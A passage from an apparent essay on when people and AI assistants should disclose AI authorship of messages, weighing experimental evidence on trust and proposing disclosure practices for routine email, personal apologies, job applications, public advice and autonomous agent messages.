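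| Embed a hidden mark | Nothing, without access to a detector | The developer | Can't tell writing from heavy editing |
| Always add a visible label | That AI was involved | The developer | Users can copy the text without it |

An assistant that doesn't mention disclosure respects the user's choice only if the user knows how the recipient might react to learning that a machine wrote the message. Participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study misjudged how they themselves would react to a disclosure, so users probably also misjudge how their friends will react. Advice from the assistant would correct that, and the best time to give it is during drafting, when the user can still add a memory or decide to write the letter alone. Once the user has sent the letter, the assistant can only help with an explanation.

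An editable disclosure line lets the user describe the AI's part accurately. Most users may delete it, since people in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* did not publicly declare that AI had written their text, but it would still have made them consider whether to disclose the AI's role.

Labelling everything would give recipients the most information, but users who dislike the label could retype the text or switch to another assistant. Some recipients would also miss the label. After reading JT's message and being told who wrote it, 22% of the AI-only group and 18% of the AI-help group could not correctly name the author, against 4% of the human group. Most of those in the two AI groups who got it wrong said "a human". Sahebi and colleagues excluded these participants from their main analysis, but an assistant's developer has to account for inattentive readers.

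### When silence costs the sender more

The CDC experiment allows a rough comparison of labelling and silence from the sender's point of view. The up-front label lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points and left trust in the CDC unchanged, while late exposure lowered that trust by 0.51 points. Let *p* be the probability that the truth comes out, and *w* the importance of a point of credibility relative to a point of trust. Labelling then costs *w* × 0.18, and silence costs *p* × 0.51 on average. Silence is the more expensive choice if

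*p* > *w* × 0.18 ÷ 0.51

If credibility and trust matter equally, the break-even probability is about 35%. It is 18% if credibility counts half as much as trust, a weighting that may suit an agency that depends on its reputation for years. The table shows how much the break-even probability changes under other reasonable assumptions.

| Assumption | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| A point of credibility counts the same as a point of trust | 35% |
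| A point of credibility counts half as much | 18% |
| Exposure also lowers credibility by 0.18 points | 26% |
| Trust falls by 0.3 points, the low end of the estimate | 60% |
| Trust falls by 0.7 points, the high end | 26% |
| Both losses count in standard deviations, not points | 61% |

The last row differs so much because people's trust ratings for the CDC varied more than their credibility ratings for the posts, so a one-point difference in trust is smaller in standardised terms than a one-point difference in credibility. We can't determine from the data which unit is right.

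The chance of exposure is also hard to estimate, and it grows the longer an organisation keeps using AI. If the practice has a 2% chance of coming out each month, the chance that it has come out passes 35% in the 22nd month. By then, though, the agency would have had almost two years of slightly more credible posts.

The result is specific to a public agency whose label did it very little harm. Nielsen Norman Group describes a trust game, run by Zoe Purcell and colleagues, in which strangers read a message from another player and decided how much real money to send. Labelling the message as AI-assisted reduced neither the amount sent nor the player's rated trustworthiness. If a label does no harm, any chance that readers will discover the AI use is a reason to include it.

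A close friend is in the opposite position, because admitting that AI wrote an apology may hurt the sender nearly as much as having someone else reveal it. The break-even probability of being found out would then be close to 100%, so a purely selfish sender would nearly always keep quiet.

The insurance experiment by Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla shows how badly this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose a liar whom nobody catches scores 3.39, the same as the company that truthfully denied using AI. That is 0.90 points more than the company that admitted using AI (2.49) and 1.27 more than the one caught lying (2.12). Lying would then score higher on average than admitting the AI use unless the chance of discovery exceeded 0.90 ÷ 1.27, or 71%.

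The method can recommend lying because it counts only the sender's gains and losses. It treats a reader's mistaken good opinion as a benefit and subtracts nothing for the mistake. It also leaves out the reader's interest in knowing and the suspicion that falls on honest writers when a sender is exposed. An assistant can reasonably explain the risk of exposure to a user, but its developers shouldn't use this calculation as their rule for when to disclose.

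### Routine mail

The recommendations below assume that recipients have a stronger claim to know AI was used when they rely on a message as evidence of the sender's own thought, feeling or skill, or when no person has checked it. That is a value judgment, though it fits the finding that people penalise AI more in personal letters than in factual texts. In every case, an assistant should refuse to write a false denial of AI use when a recipient asks who wrote something. The insurer's results give some support for that rule, but it depends mainly on valuing honesty.

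For scheduling, status updates and ordinary requests that the user reads before sending, the assistant should add no label or warning. It should build the draft from the user's own points and flag any promise or fact the user did not supply. The evidence is fairly good, since JT lost almost no trust by using AI for his work email unless it had done all the writing. The claim that the recipient of a meeting request has too little at stake to need a label is a value judgment.

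If every message carried a disclosure line, people would soon stop reading it. The European Commission worries about this "banner blindness" even for chatbots. Participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study might still object to leaving the line off dull emails, since they called disclosure important without making an exception for such messages, and developers who omit it are overruling them. An honest answer to anyone who asks protects the few recipients who care.

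### Personal thanks and apologies

Before writing a personal letter, the assistant should ask what happened and what the user wants to say, then draft from the answers. If the user wants a finished letter from a one-line request, the assistant should mention once that people often think much less of a friend when they learn that AI wrote such a letter. It can then offer an editable sentence in the user's own voice, such as "I had help finding the words, but I mean all of this", and leave the decision to the user.

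The warning rests on several experiments that found large losses for senders of AI-written thanks and apologies. The suggested sentence is a guess. It matches the most common reason readers gave for John's use of AI, but nobody seems to have tested whether it helps a sender more than a plain label does. Asking for the user's own material is also partly a guess, because Japanese readers rated letter writers lower even when AI contributed only a small share.

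Letting the user decide whether to disclose the assistant's help is a value judgment, and people who put the recipient first will find it too weak. The friend has the strongest claim to know but may never find out. However, an assistant that insisted on telling the friend would be interfering in a relationship it knows only from the user's side, and users could evade a disclosure requirement by copying the text.

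Others will find the warning patronising, especially people who struggle to write because they are grieving, have a disability or are using a second language. The assistant should skip it when the user has already supplied the substance of the letter.

If a user has already sent a generated apology and asks what to do, the assistant should suggest telling the recipient soon and personally that AI wrote it. Schilke and Reimann found that people who admitted using AI kept more trust than people whom someone else had exposed, although their comparison doesn't show whether admitting it late is as good as admitting it early.

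### Job applications

A job applicant should find out the employer's rules on AI before using an assistant, and the assistant should ask about them at the start. If the employer forbids AI, the assistant should offer practice questions or general advice but not write the cover letter. If the employer requires disclosure, the assistant should draft a precise line, such as "I wrote this letter and used AI to correct the English". If there is no rule, the applicant can reasonably send an AI-edited letter without a label, provided its content is true and the applicant could defend all of it in an interview.

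According to Sahebi and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues found in 2022 that applicants who used AI help seemed less competent and less warm, and were less likely to be hired. Applicants who disclose AI help are therefore at a disadvantage to those who stay silent, so few will volunteer it. A second-language applicant may be penalized just for correcting grammar. The views that applicants should not bear this disadvantage alone, and that responsibility should fall on employers, who can set one rule for everybody, are judgments about fairness.

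Employers can reply that they read cover letters partly to see how an applicant thinks and writes, so an unlabelled AI letter misleads them whether or not they have a rule about AI. This objection is serious for jobs that involve writing, and for those the assistant should advise the applicant to write the letter alone or disclose the help, even if the advertisement doesn't mention AI. The objection is weaker for a warehouse job, because the letter is poor evidence of how well somebody would do the work.

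### Public advice

When an agency, charity or company publishes advice that AI helped write, the assistant should label it from the start. The label should describe the AI's part, name the people who checked the text, and be visible without clicking. An agency should label the advice even if human review exempts it from the EU's labelling duty.

The CDC experiment supports this timing. Research on news labels supports mentioning the human check, though doing so restored only part of readers' confidence. The recommendation also relies on the value judgment that citizens should know how public bodies produce advice, even when the advice is correct. Based on the break-even calculation alone, an agency could stay silent if it was confident that nobody would find out.

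The main danger of labeling a message as AI-generated is that people may disregard advice that would have helped them. UVA Darden describes two experiments by Luca Cian and colleagues, with more than 4,000 participants, in which an "AI-generated" label lowered trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the stories were true or false. The harm is small if a CDC reader learns slightly less about strep throat, but a family that doubts a flood warning could be in danger.

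Urgent warnings should therefore be an exception. An official should approve each one, and the agency should explain its use of AI on a permanent public page instead of in the warning. The EU guidelines also exempt safety warnings that a public official has approved. The exception brings back some risk that the use of AI will be exposed, but it would be hard to accuse the agency of concealing a practice it had already described.

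### Messages that an agent sends itself

If nobody reads a message before it goes out, the assistant should disclose that it wrote the message, whatever the user prefers. The notice should be at the top and name the person responsible, for example: "An AI assistant wrote and sent this message for Alex, who has not read it. You can reach Alex at this number." The assistant should repeat the disclosure when a new person joins the exchange and answer honestly whenever somebody asks. If a user approves 200 messages with one click, the assistant should treat them as unread.

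In the EU this disclosure is mostly a legal duty, although the Act doesn't require the words "who has not read it". Elsewhere, the decision to disclose depends more on values than on evidence. Recipients of an agent's email can't assume that a person noticed what it promises, as they could with a reviewed email, and they may need to know that before cancelling a holiday or sending money.

In the experiments on sales and freight calls, fewer customers bought and fewer drivers responded when the chatbot identified itself, so disclosure has a downside for the user. A small business whose agent discloses that it is a machine could lose work to one whose agent doesn't, which is a good reason to require disclosure by law rather than leave it to each developer.

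A user can also object that the dividing line is in the wrong place. Someone who dictates every point of a message and lets an agent send it must disclose, while someone who skims a generated draft and presses "send" need not, despite contributing far less. This would be unfair if disclosure were meant to measure effort, but its purpose here is to warn the recipient that no person has checked the final words, and careful instructions don't change that. The user can avoid the label by reading the message before the agent sends it.
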